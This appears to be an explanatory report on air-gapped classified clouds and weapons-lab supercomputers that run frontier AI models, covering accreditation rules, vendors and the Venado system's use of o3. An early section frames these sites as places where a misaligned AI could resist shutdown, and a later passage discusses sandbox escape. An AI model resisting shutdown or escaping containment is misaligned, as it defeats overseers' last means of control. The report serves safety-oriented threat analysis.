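# Air-gapped classified clouds and supercomputers that run advanced AI models

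## Classified networks, air gaps and why AI models are put behind them

An air-gapped classified cloud is a group of data centers that rents out storage and computing power much as a commercial cloud does, but is separated by an air gap, meaning it has no ordinary network connection to the internet or any other less trusted network. The US government uses such clouds, and supercomputers at its nuclear weapons laboratories, for information that its rules bar from public systems. Since 2024 it has also used these systems to run frontier AI models, which are close to the best that AI companies can build.

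Agencies put AI models on classified networks because the data there cannot leave. An intelligence analyst who wants a language model to compare two hundred secret reports may not paste them into a public chatbot, so the model has to run on the network where the reports are stored. Pressure also comes from the White House. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that President Trump had signed a memo in June to speed up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies.

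These deployments raise two questions. The first is how an AI model is run and updated offline, including how the files get in, how far the model falls behind the public version, and what its developer can still see or control. The second is what staff, software, spare parts and electricity the systems still need from outside, and how long a site could keep a model running if these stopped coming.

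The second question matters particularly to AI safety researchers. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and the last resort against it is to switch it off. A hardened military site with its own guards and generators, and no outside connection, sometimes comes up as a place where such an AI could resist a shutdown. Whether it could depends on practical matters like fuel, failed parts and who has the keys. The sites that house classified AI systems are among the closest existing examples.

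### Levels of classification

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines the three standard classification levels. An authorized official may classify information as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. For Secret, the expected damage must be serious, and for Top Secret, "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

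Under the same order, anyone who extracts or summarizes classified material has to carry its markings over to the new document. If a model summarizes a Secret report, the user has to treat the summary as Secret, and presumably any stored log of the exchange too. An AI company that normally collects logs on its own servers cannot collect these.

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, creates a category called Restricted Data, which includes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. This information is classified from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. The category is separate from the three classification levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. Public Intelligence's copy of an early Pentagon cloud guide, *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG) Version 1* (2015), lists the executive order and the Act as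 the two grounds for classification. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, grants its own clearance, called Q, for this work.

Much Top Secret intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is material about intelligence sources, methods and analysis. To access it, someone with a Top Secret clearance also needs admission to the particular compartment.

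### The networks and the rooms

Each level has its own networks. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the Pentagon's main network for Secret information. It uses the same protocols as the internet and has its own websites and e-mail, but it is a separate system. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries Top Secret information and SCI. The weapons laboratories have their own classified networks for Restricted Data.

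These are large systems in everyday use. Doug Cossa, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, told a conference that more than a million users depended on JWICS (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Department of Defense calls it a global intelligence network, and one official said that its users now treated it as "the daily system". With so many users, an air gap cannot guarantee secrecy, because people can take information out themselves. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old Air National Guard technician, had JWICS access that let him view intelligence files, and hundreds of classified documents ended up on Discord, a chat platform with no connection to JWICS.

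People may handle SCI only in an accredited room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"). The rule comes from *ICD 705*, a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It covers storing, processing and discussing SCI, so it applies to servers as well as meeting rooms. According to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), a secure facility can be a room, a building or some other space. One SCIF may be a small office with two terminals and another a whole data center, and an analyst in the office can use a model that runs in the data center.

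### Accreditation

A system may process classified data only after a government official has formally accepted the risk of running it. This decision is called accreditation, though official documents now mostly call it authorization and call the resulting permission an authority to operate. The intelligence agencies changed their terminology in 2015 with ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, but cloud companies still describe their classified regions as accredited.

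For Pentagon data up to Secret, the rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. DISA sorts cloud services into four Impact Levels:

| Impact Level | What it may hold | How users reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
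| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | For most Pentagon users, the unclassified military network |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | For most Pentagon users, the unclassified military network |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |

The requirements change most between Levels 5 and 6. A Level 6 cloud must run on dedicated equipment in facilities approved for classified processing, as a closed environment with its own storage and management systems. The provider therefore cannot administer it from the consoles that run its public cloud. DISA still expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. Different military and federal customers may share the machines, with only software separating them.

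Approval takes two steps. After a security assessment, DISA grants a provisional authorization to a particular service. An official at the military organization that wants to use the service then weighs the risk to that organization's data and issues an authority to operate. A finished application that runs on someone else's approved cloud inherits part of that cloud's compliance but still needs its own provisional authorization. This rule would apply to an AI company that sold its model as a hosted service inside another firm's Secret cloud.

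DISA's levels stop at Secret, and the intelligence community supplies the clouds above that. Systems there come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, whose current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024. An authorization under the directive is a management decision to explicitly accept a defined level of risk for one system in one environment. Only a government employee can make that decision, which can be to approve, approve with conditions, or deny. The official must approve a system separately on each "fabric", meaning the Top Secret, Secret or Unclassified network, so approving an AI service on a Secret network does not authorize it on a Top Secret one. Agencies should accept each other's security assessments as far as is practical but still test whatever is configured differently in the new environment.

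The official who accredits a system weighs security against mission needs, cost, schedule, counterintelligence, civil liberties and other factors. The directive has no separate test of how an AI model behaves. An official could count bad behavior as a security risk, but an authority to operate is not evidence that anyone has examined a model for misalignment.

The security controls for classified systems come largely from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, selects which of those controls a national security system needs, with extra ones for classified information. President Trump re-established the committee in June 2026 and named the director of the National Security Agency as national manager for such systems, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems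 Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

### What a deployed model consists of

An AI model in use has four main parts. The first is the weights, the numbers learned in training. They are stored in ordinary files, whose total size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

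The serving software loads the weights, takes in users' requests and returns the answers. It runs on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. These are most often graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Their fast memory has to hold the weights plus some working data for each conversation. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of this memory, so the 400-billion-weight model would fit in one machine, but larger models or more users need more machines.

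The last part is the safety stack, which is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around the model. Some of these are smaller AI models with their own weights. The safety stack is separate from the main model's weights, so a copy of those weights doesn't include it. The copy does keep behavior the model learned in training, such as refusing certain requests.

A model needs no internet connection to produce an answer, a process called inference. The serving software cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers. The accelerators pass those numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights at each layer, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. All the data this loop needs is already in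 the machine's memory. If the model is spread over several servers, they need a fast network between them, but it can be entirely local.

The services around the model usually make the outside connections. A web search tool needs internet access, and telemetry, the usage and error data that helps a developer notice faults and abuse, normally goes to the developer's own servers. Some commercial software periodically contacts its vendor's licence server and may stop working if it gets no reply. Updates and security patches come from public download sites. On a classified network, the operators must do without each of these or build a local replacement, such as search over the agency's own documents or a licence server on the isolated network.

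DISA asks for something similar even on unclassified clouds. At Levels 4 and 5, it wants a service to keep working if the Pentagon cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict. The provider has to use its own infrastructure to supply any internet functions the service relies on, such as the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into addresses. The Pentagon was already asking this of cloud companies, whether or not they ran AI models. Operating without the internet is a much weaker requirement than operating without deliveries, repair staff or the power grid.

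### An isolated network, a sealed site and a sandbox

The air gap around a classified cloud surrounds a whole network, so users can be across the country from the computer they are using and still be inside the gap. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a Secret cloud with three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to SIPRNet. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, which also spans several regions. Customers connect to it from their own sites over dedicated high-capacity links.

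The links between such sites often run over long-distance fiber that also carries other traffic. Devices at each end encrypt the data before it leaves and decrypt it on arrival, so anyone who taps the line gets nothing readable. Along these links, the separation depends on encryption and on having no ordinary connection to outside networks at either end, rather than on a literal air gap.

Under DISA's guide, a locked room or cage inside a commercial data center, or even a set of closed cabinets, can count as part of a Pentagon site if the equipment is dedicated and the Pentagon extends its own network to it. Classified equipment may need stronger physical protection than that, but a company can still own the building and make its own arrangements for cooling and power.

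Air-gapped networks also take in new material constantly. Cossa described how his agency delivers software to Secret and Top Secret networks from a pipeline on the unclassified side. Staff inspect the material that crosses, and some sites use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction.

An air-gapped system can also be a single sealed room, where the computers connect only to each other and people have to be inside to use them. One generator might power it and one team might run it. If the room fails, the service is lost, whereas a cloud with several regions may lose one and keep running in the others. But the cloud needs more staff and has more buildings and long-distance lines to maintain. An estimate of how long an "air-gapped system" could last without help is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which of the two it covers.

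A software sandbox is a much weaker barrier than a classified network or an air gap. It is a restricted environment on a computer that developers use, for example, to let an AI agent run code without touching the rest of the machine. The computer usually has a network connection, and only software rules stop the program from using it. A bug or a careless setting can let the program out of the sandbox, and it may then reach the internet. On an air-gapped network, an escaped program would have no such route to the internet, but it might still reach other machines on the classified network, including machines in other cities.

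## Commercial clouds rebuilt for secret and top-secret work

The clouds that run AI models for US intelligence agencies and the military were built before the models. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, and Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became generally available in 2021. Both companies had already copied storage, databases and user accounts behind the air gap, so they could add a language model as one more service, though Microsoft's first attempt still took 18 months.

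### How a company copies its cloud

A cloud company has to build its own copies of the login and certificate systems inside an air-gapped cloud, because a public data center may rely on systems in another city. If that data center were unplugged from the internet, users might be unable to log in, and servers would stop trusting each other as their certificates expired.

Microsoft's government clouds have data centers, fiber and a staff of US citizens separate from those of its commercial service, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). The Top Secret facilities also meet the SCIF standards of ICD 705. A cloud region usually contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, far enough apart that one fire or power failure should not stop them all.

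The control plane is the software that carries out a request such as "start forty machines with GPUs". It checks that the customer has permission, finds free hardware, starts the machines and records the cost. In a public cloud, parts of the control plane may serve many regions at once, but an isolated region must run all of it locally. Microsoft sells a small version of its Azure cloud for customers' own buildings, in connected and disconnected forms. In the connected form, the control plane stays in Microsoft's region and manages the customer's machines remotely. In the disconnected form, it runs on the customer's site inside a single virtual machine, as Microsoft (2026) explained when it extended the product to large AI models.

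Programs written for Azure normally log in through a standard software library, which can contact a public Microsoft address to check that a login server is genuine. This check would fail in the Secret and Top Secret clouds because their login servers are not in the public directory. *Authentication in Air-Gapped Clouds*, a personal page by the developer adamdost-0, includes a sample program that skips the check on any cloud outside the public list.

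The region also has to store its own encryption keys and issue its own certificates, the files servers use to prove their identity to each other. It needs a trustworthy clock because certificates and login sessions are valid only between set times, and servers whose clocks drift apart begin to reject each other. A public data center can get the time from the internet, while an isolated one needs a local source such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. Rack2Cloud, an engineering blog, argues that disconnected systems fail because a program relied on an outside service without anyone noticing, and rarely because they run out of storage or computing power. The blog offers no figures, but it sensibly proposes testing a system by cutting the connection and then trying to change a password or restore a backup.

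Programmers also routinely download other people's code from the internet as they build their own. On an isolated network, the same command has to fetch that code from a local repository, which staff stock with copies they have brought in. *Hybrid Disconnected*, an architecture guide by emeaappgbb, works through the change for a fictional insurance company. The disconnected version of the company's software has a local login system, a local store of packaged programs, and open-source monitoring tools instead of Microsoft's.

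The company then adds its services one at a time. Each must work without its usual outside connections and get its own authorization, so the classified catalog is smaller than the public one. Microsoft's Secret cloud had a little over 35 services when it gained its Impact Level 6 authorization, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* reports that the Secret cloud had 73 services by August 2021 and that the new Top Secret cloud opened with more than 60. The company's public catalog in 2026 lists more than 200 products. These counts come from different years and may define a service differently, so the comparison is rough.

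When a classified cloud closely copies the commercial one, customers can write and test software on an unclassified system and then move it to the classified one with few changes. Microsoft calls this "build low and deploy high".

AI models also need accelerators inside the isolated buildings. A classified region can use only the chips on its own network, whereas a public service that runs short of GPUs can send some of its work to another region. Microsoft added Nvidia's H200 chips to its Secret and Top Secret clouds in December 2025, according to its *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025).

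### Microsoft's GPT-4 deployment

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Nearly all the public detail comes from an interview that William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technology, gave to Bloomberg News, reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024).

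Chappell said his team started in 2022, unsure how to build the system, and spent 18 months on it. The work included overhauling Microsoft's existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The team then placed the model and its key supporting elements in an air-gapped environment on a network that only the US government could reach. About 10,000 people would in theory have access. The service went live on May 2, five days before the announcement, and Chappell said it was already answering questions and could write code.

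The intelligence community had not yet tested or accredited the system, so "live" meant that it worked, not that agencies had cleared it for general use with Top Secret material. Testers could have been asking it harmless questions. The 10,000 figure was the maximum number of people who could get access, and Bloomberg did not report how many used it.

No outside body confirmed Chappell's account at the time, so Microsoft is the only source for the 18 months, the Iowa machine and the isolation of the network. The CIA and ODNI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and The Stack, a technology news site, based its story on the Bloomberg interview. The lack of confirmation does not make his description implausible.

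Microsoft also claimed that no major large language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI, had made a rival claim a year earlier. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network* carried its announcement that it was deploying a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Hobbyists were also running small open-weight models on disconnected laptops in 2023. Microsoft's claim is defensible only if "major" means a model near the frontier, as GPT-4 was.

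Chappell described the model as static, meaning that it could read files but could not learn from them or from the internet. He wanted to keep the model from absorbing secret information and then revealing it to someone else. Ordinary inference never changes a model's weights, in a public chatbot or a classified one. A public chatbot learns from its users only if the company saves their conversations and trains a later version on them. Microsoft was in effect promising not to do that training.

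A static model can still leak information if the search system around it retrieves a document that the user has no right to see. The model may summarize the document for that user without having learned anything from it. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, so the system must enforce permissions on the files.

Intelligence officials disagreed about how much such a system was worth. A month earlier, Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA, had told a conference that there was a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data, and that the first country to do so would win. The chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was much more skeptical, and The Stack quoted him as calling language models "a really sketchy technology for analysts who have a profound obligation to be right". He was judging the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than those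 that later reached the classified clouds.

Formal approval came on January 16, 2025, eight months after the system went live. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI, the company's service for renting out OpenAI's models, could operate in the Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503. The service offered GPT-4o, a newer model. It was authorized along with 25 other products, including Azure Machine Learning, which lets agencies run open-source models or train their own. In April, Phillips (2025) reported for Microsoft in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that DISA had authorized Azure OpenAI for Secret data in early February. These statements also come from the company, but they are easier to trust than the 2024 interview because any agency that wanted to use the service could check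 its authorization.

A year later, Microsoft released GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, in both classified clouds at once (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026). In September 2026 the company added GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work. The announcement, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), does not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds, though readers can easily mistake "available to government" for "available on classified networks".

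### Amazon's regions and the models in them

Amazon's classified business grew out of a 2013 partnership with the intelligence community, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. In 2014, AWS opened Top Secret-East, which it calls the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It opened its first Secret region in 2017 and added Top Secret-West in 2021. ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region* reports that the western region's availability zones are geographically separate from those in the east. AWS announced Secret-West in June 2025, and the region was live by October 22, according to the company's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*.

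Customers at each level therefore had only one AWS region for seven or eight years. Within a region, customers can protect against the loss of a data center by copying data synchronously between availability zones, so each change reaches both zones before the system confirms it. Copying between regions is asynchronous, so the distant copy runs slightly behind. If a whole region fails, the customer can continue working in the other region but may lose the most recent changes. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, welcomed Secret-West as a backup site for software needed in combat.

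If one region goes down, an application moves to another only if the customer has designed it to do so. The second region also needs a copy of the model and enough accelerators to run it. AWS has not said publicly whether every model it offers is available in both regions at each classification level.

AWS rents out AI models through Bedrock, which lets customers choose a model and send it text through a single interface while AWS runs the machines. Bedrock became available in the Top Secret cloud in January 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists two models at launch, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Titan Text Embeddings v2. Titan turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. An agency can use Titan to help find relevant reports, then give those reports to Claude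 with an analyst's question.

The Top Secret version did not yet have some features of the public service, including Knowledge Bases, which sets up this kind of document search for the customer, and Agents, which lets a model carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Early users could search their own documents with Bedrock, but they had to build more of the system themselves.

The Secret-East region got Bedrock on November 22, 2025, ten months after the Top Secret cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government version of a newer Anthropic model, along with Amazon's Nova Lite and the same Titan model. Unlike the earlier announcement, it also includes agents.

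Besides Bedrock, Claude reached classified networks through an agreement Anthropic made in 2024 with AWS and Palantir, a data analysis company whose software the military already used. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir and AWS supplied the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted the model. Anthropic therefore did not have to build a classified data center, but it depended on the two companies for everything except the model itself.

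At an AWS conference in June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave some official confirmation that people were using these systems. She called a new chatbot and other AI applications in the secret and top-secret clouds "a gamechanger", according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*. The report does not identify the chatbot or its underlying model.

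In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. The plan would add almost 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, across AWS's Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its service for unclassified government work. Amazon did not say how much would go to each, so the amount for air-gapped systems is unclear.

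AWS is also trying to bring in more customers with a $1 billion program to help intelligence agencies move their work to its cloud (Edwards, 2026, *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments*).

### Defense contractors and the nuclear weapons agency

Much classified work takes place inside private companies. Until 2026 a contractor that designed a secret aircraft or radar generally had to buy and run its own isolated computers, which made it hard to use a large AI model. At the end of June 2026 AWS opened its Secret Cloud for Industry, a service for cleared contractors and research institutions.

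The service runs in the existing Secret-East region and has a provisional authorization from DISA at Impact Level 6. A contractor first gets approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees classified work in industry, then connects its existing secure facility to the region over a private line. Amazon says Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reported that, according to AWS executive Dave Levy, contractors could set up a classified environment in days instead of months. This presumably applies to customers who already have an approved facility and a connection, since both are likely to take longer than that to arrange.

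The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced its own cloud on June 30, 2026. NNSA built it with AWS to hold data that is both Secret and Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons design. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud authorized across the whole agency for such data. Weapons laboratories and production plants in different states can now use the same engineering, simulation and data analysis tools.

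The cloud will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. NNSA did not name a model, and it is unclear whether a frontier language model was running there at launch.

### Copies that fit in the customer's building

A government that wants an air-gapped cloud can connect to a region that AWS or Microsoft runs, or it can have a small copy of a commercial cloud installed in its own building.

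Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped consists of hardware and software that run in a customer's or partner's data center and never need to connect to Google's public cloud. The control plane, login system and other services all run on site. The customer can have Google, another company or its own staff operate it. In April 2025 Google said the product was authorized for US Secret and Top Secret work, and in August 2025 it made its Gemini models generally available on it.

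Microsoft's disconnected product works similarly. Customers manage it with the same portal and command-line tools as in the public Azure cloud, and from 2026 they can use it to run large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

A model that runs in a customer's own data center is not necessarily air-gapped. On December 2, 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would be offered in customers' data centers through a product called AI Factories. Amazon described this as a way for regulated industries to keep sensitive work under their control, but did not describe it as air-gapped.

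CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to large AI companies, and Leidos, a defense contractor, proposed another arrangement in July 2026. CoreWeave would install its AI platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would handle accreditation, security design and cyber operations, and connect the platform to the agencies' work. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) argues that clearance limits such projects more than chip supply does. The division of labor fits that argument, since CoreWeave already has the chips and Leidos has experience with classified systems. The companies have not yet announced a working site.

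These smaller systems are more relevant than the large clouds to whether an isolated site could keep a model running by itself. A site with its own control plane can still start machines and approve logins after losing every outside link, but it has fewer spare machines than a region with several data centers.

### Allied governments

Several allies have bought classified clouds from the same American companies. Britain's three main intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, reportedly signed a deal with AWS in 2021 for data analysis and AI. The agencies have published little about the system's design, so it is hard to say how isolated it is. In September 2025, the British Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud based on the company's air-gapped product.

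Australia announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud in the country. The government expected to spend at least A$2 billion on it over a decade. NATO's communications agency signed a contract in November 2025 for Google's air-gapped cloud, to support a training and analysis center in Poland.

These buyers keep their data at home but still depend on American companies for the software and, in most cases, the accelerators. A long interruption in supply could therefore affect an allied site even if its own country were untouched.

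### Suppliers to US classified networks in 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX is included because it now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. Reflection is a newer startup backed by Nvidia. Some of the eight mainly supply models, and others mainly supply the clouds that run them.

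The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7". DISA's guide has no Level 7, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much money was involved. The list shows which companies had agreed to supply AI, but it gives little evidence of what was running in May.

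By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said that users of Maven, a military data analysis system that Palantir runs, had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His comparison deserves some caution because he had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and was defending the department's decision to drop the company's models, but it indicates that both replacements were in use.

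Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits on how the military could use Claude. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also called relying on one model a mistake. The change may not extend to every agency, since Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

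GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used AI service, is an unclassified platform, so it is not one of these systems. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026.

The table lists the systems by operator. It includes the models named in public announcements, though an agency may have replaced or removed them since.

| System | Operator | Level | Models announced | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
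| Isolated GPT-4 service | Microsoft | Intended for Top Secret; not yet accredited at launch | GPT-4-based model | May 2024 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Microsoft | Top Secret | GPT-4o, then GPT-5.2 | January 2025; January 2026 |
| Azure Government Secret | Microsoft | Secret (Impact Level 6) | OpenAI models, then GPT-5.2 | February 2025; January 2026 |
| AWS Top Secret cloud | AWS | Top Secret | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Titan embeddings | Regions 2014 and 2021; models January 2025 |
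| AWS Secret-East | AWS | Secret | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Nova Lite, Titan embeddings | Region 2017; models November 2025 |
| AWS Secret-West | AWS | Secret | None named at launch | October 2025 |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | AWS, within Secret-East | Secret (Impact Level 6) | None named at launch | June 2026 |
| Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud | NNSA with AWS | Secret and Restricted Data | None named at launch | June 2026 |
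| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Google, a partner or the customer | Up to Top Secret | Gemini | Authorization April 2025; models August 2025 |
| CoreWeave platform in SCIFs | CoreWeave and Leidos | Classified intelligence | None named | Plan announced July 2026 |

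## Classified supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

At the nuclear weapons laboratories, the government owns a supercomputer on the laboratory site, laboratory staff run it, and an AI developer's model is installed on it. In a classified cloud, by contrast, a company owns the computers and rents them to many agencies. The main laboratory example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that runs OpenAI's o3. Scientists at the other two weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, also use Venado.

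NNSA owns the laboratories but hires contractors to manage them, so the people who run Venado work for Triad National Security rather than NNSA. But Triad exists to manage Los Alamos and doesn't sell computing to anyone else.

A supercomputer also allocates its chips differently from a cloud. It consists of thousands of servers, called nodes, on an internal network fast enough for one calculation to use all of them. A scientist submits a job to a queue, and a program called a scheduler assigns nodes to the job and takes them back when it ends. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 16 login nodes and 11,424 nodes for queued jobs on El Capitan, the lab's largest machine. A chatbot is poorly suited to a queue because it has to stay loaded in memory and answer within seconds. Operators can permanently reserve some nodes for it or run it on separate machines, as Livermore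 chose to do for its chat service. Los Alamos has not said publicly how it divides Venado.

With this design, the laboratory doesn't depend on a cloud company's control plane or staff. But there is only one Venado, and if it stops, all three laboratories lose o3. NNSA also has an AWS cloud, so it now has both designs.

### Venado and o3

Los Alamos, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Nvidia designed Venado together and cut the ribbon on April 15, 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper Superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator in one package. It also has 920 Grace CPU Superchips, which have no accelerator and mostly suit conventional simulations. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave these figures in August 2025, when Venado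 was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

By April 2026 it had slipped to 22nd, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which put its speed at about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second. That seems too fast for 22nd place, since top-ranked El Capitan peaks at 2.79 exaflops. The two speeds are almost certainly for different kinds of arithmetic. The ranking uses 64-bit numbers, which physics simulations often need, whereas AI models can run on much less precise ones. Ten exaflops divided among 2,560 chips is about 4 petaflops each, which matches Nvidia's advertised maximum for 8-bit arithmetic.

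OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories on January 30, 2025. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a plan to work with Microsoft and install "o1 or another o-series model". These reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Los Alamos had already helped OpenAI assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025.

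Sources differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described the move as a plan. On May 15, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described it as under way. The laboratory's announcement of August 28 put it "earlier this year", but Vox dated it to August. The move may have taken all summer, or Vox may have used the date of the announcement. Vox also reported that scientists used the system for a wide range of research before the move, which would mean that o3 spent up to three months outside the classified network, but the laboratory's wording suggests that the move came first.

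Los Alamos National Laboratory lists the study of plutonium aging and of safeguards against biological threats as classified work for Venado. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so scientists have to use simulations, old test data and laboratory experiments to judge whether decades-old plutonium will still perform as designed. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, also mentioned analyzing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running facilities more efficiently as uses of AI across the agency.

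Public accounts rarely distinguish o3's work from the rest of what Venado does. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox that his staff could give a simulated weapon a defect and blow it up a thousand different ways. Physics programs run those simulations, and a language model can't replace them. o3 is more likely to help scientists write code, search through reports and come up with materials to test. They type questions to it from their desktop computers, much as they would to ChatGPT.

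The o3 model does not automatically have access to all of the laboratory's data. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, off any network that users can reach. Someone would have to load that data onto a system the model can read.

Demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start, according to Grider. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. This is one manager's impression, unsupported by usage figures. If he is right, switching the model off would already disrupt work at three laboratories, which gives people there a reason to keep it on. They do not seem to have thought much about needing to switch it off for safety. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he didn't think he had ever discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues.

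### How much of the machine a model needs

Since the weights have to fit in the accelerators' fast memory, the minimum number of chips is:

minimum chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (memory per chip × usable share)

Parameters are the individual weights. The usable share is the fraction of memory left for weights after operators reserve some for conversations and supporting software. The result has to be rounded up to a whole chip.

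OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so this estimate uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters at one byte each. Its weights occupy 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and all of it is usable, the model needs 11 chips (1,000 ÷ 96 = 10.4), which leaves almost no memory for conversations. With a more realistic usable share of 75 percent, it needs 14 chips.

Los Alamos has not announced how much memory each of Venado's Grace Hopper chips has. Nvidia sold the chip with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of fast memory. The 96-gigabyte version is more likely because it came out first and Venado was installed early. The table shows both possibilities along with El Capitan, whose AMD chips have about 137 gigabytes each.

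| Machine | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 1 byte, all memory usable | At 1 byte, 75% usable | At 2 bytes, 75% usable | Chips in the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venado, if 96 GB | 96 GB | 11 | 14 | 28 | 2,560 |
| Venado, if 144 GB | 144 GB | 7 | 10 | 19 | 2,560 |
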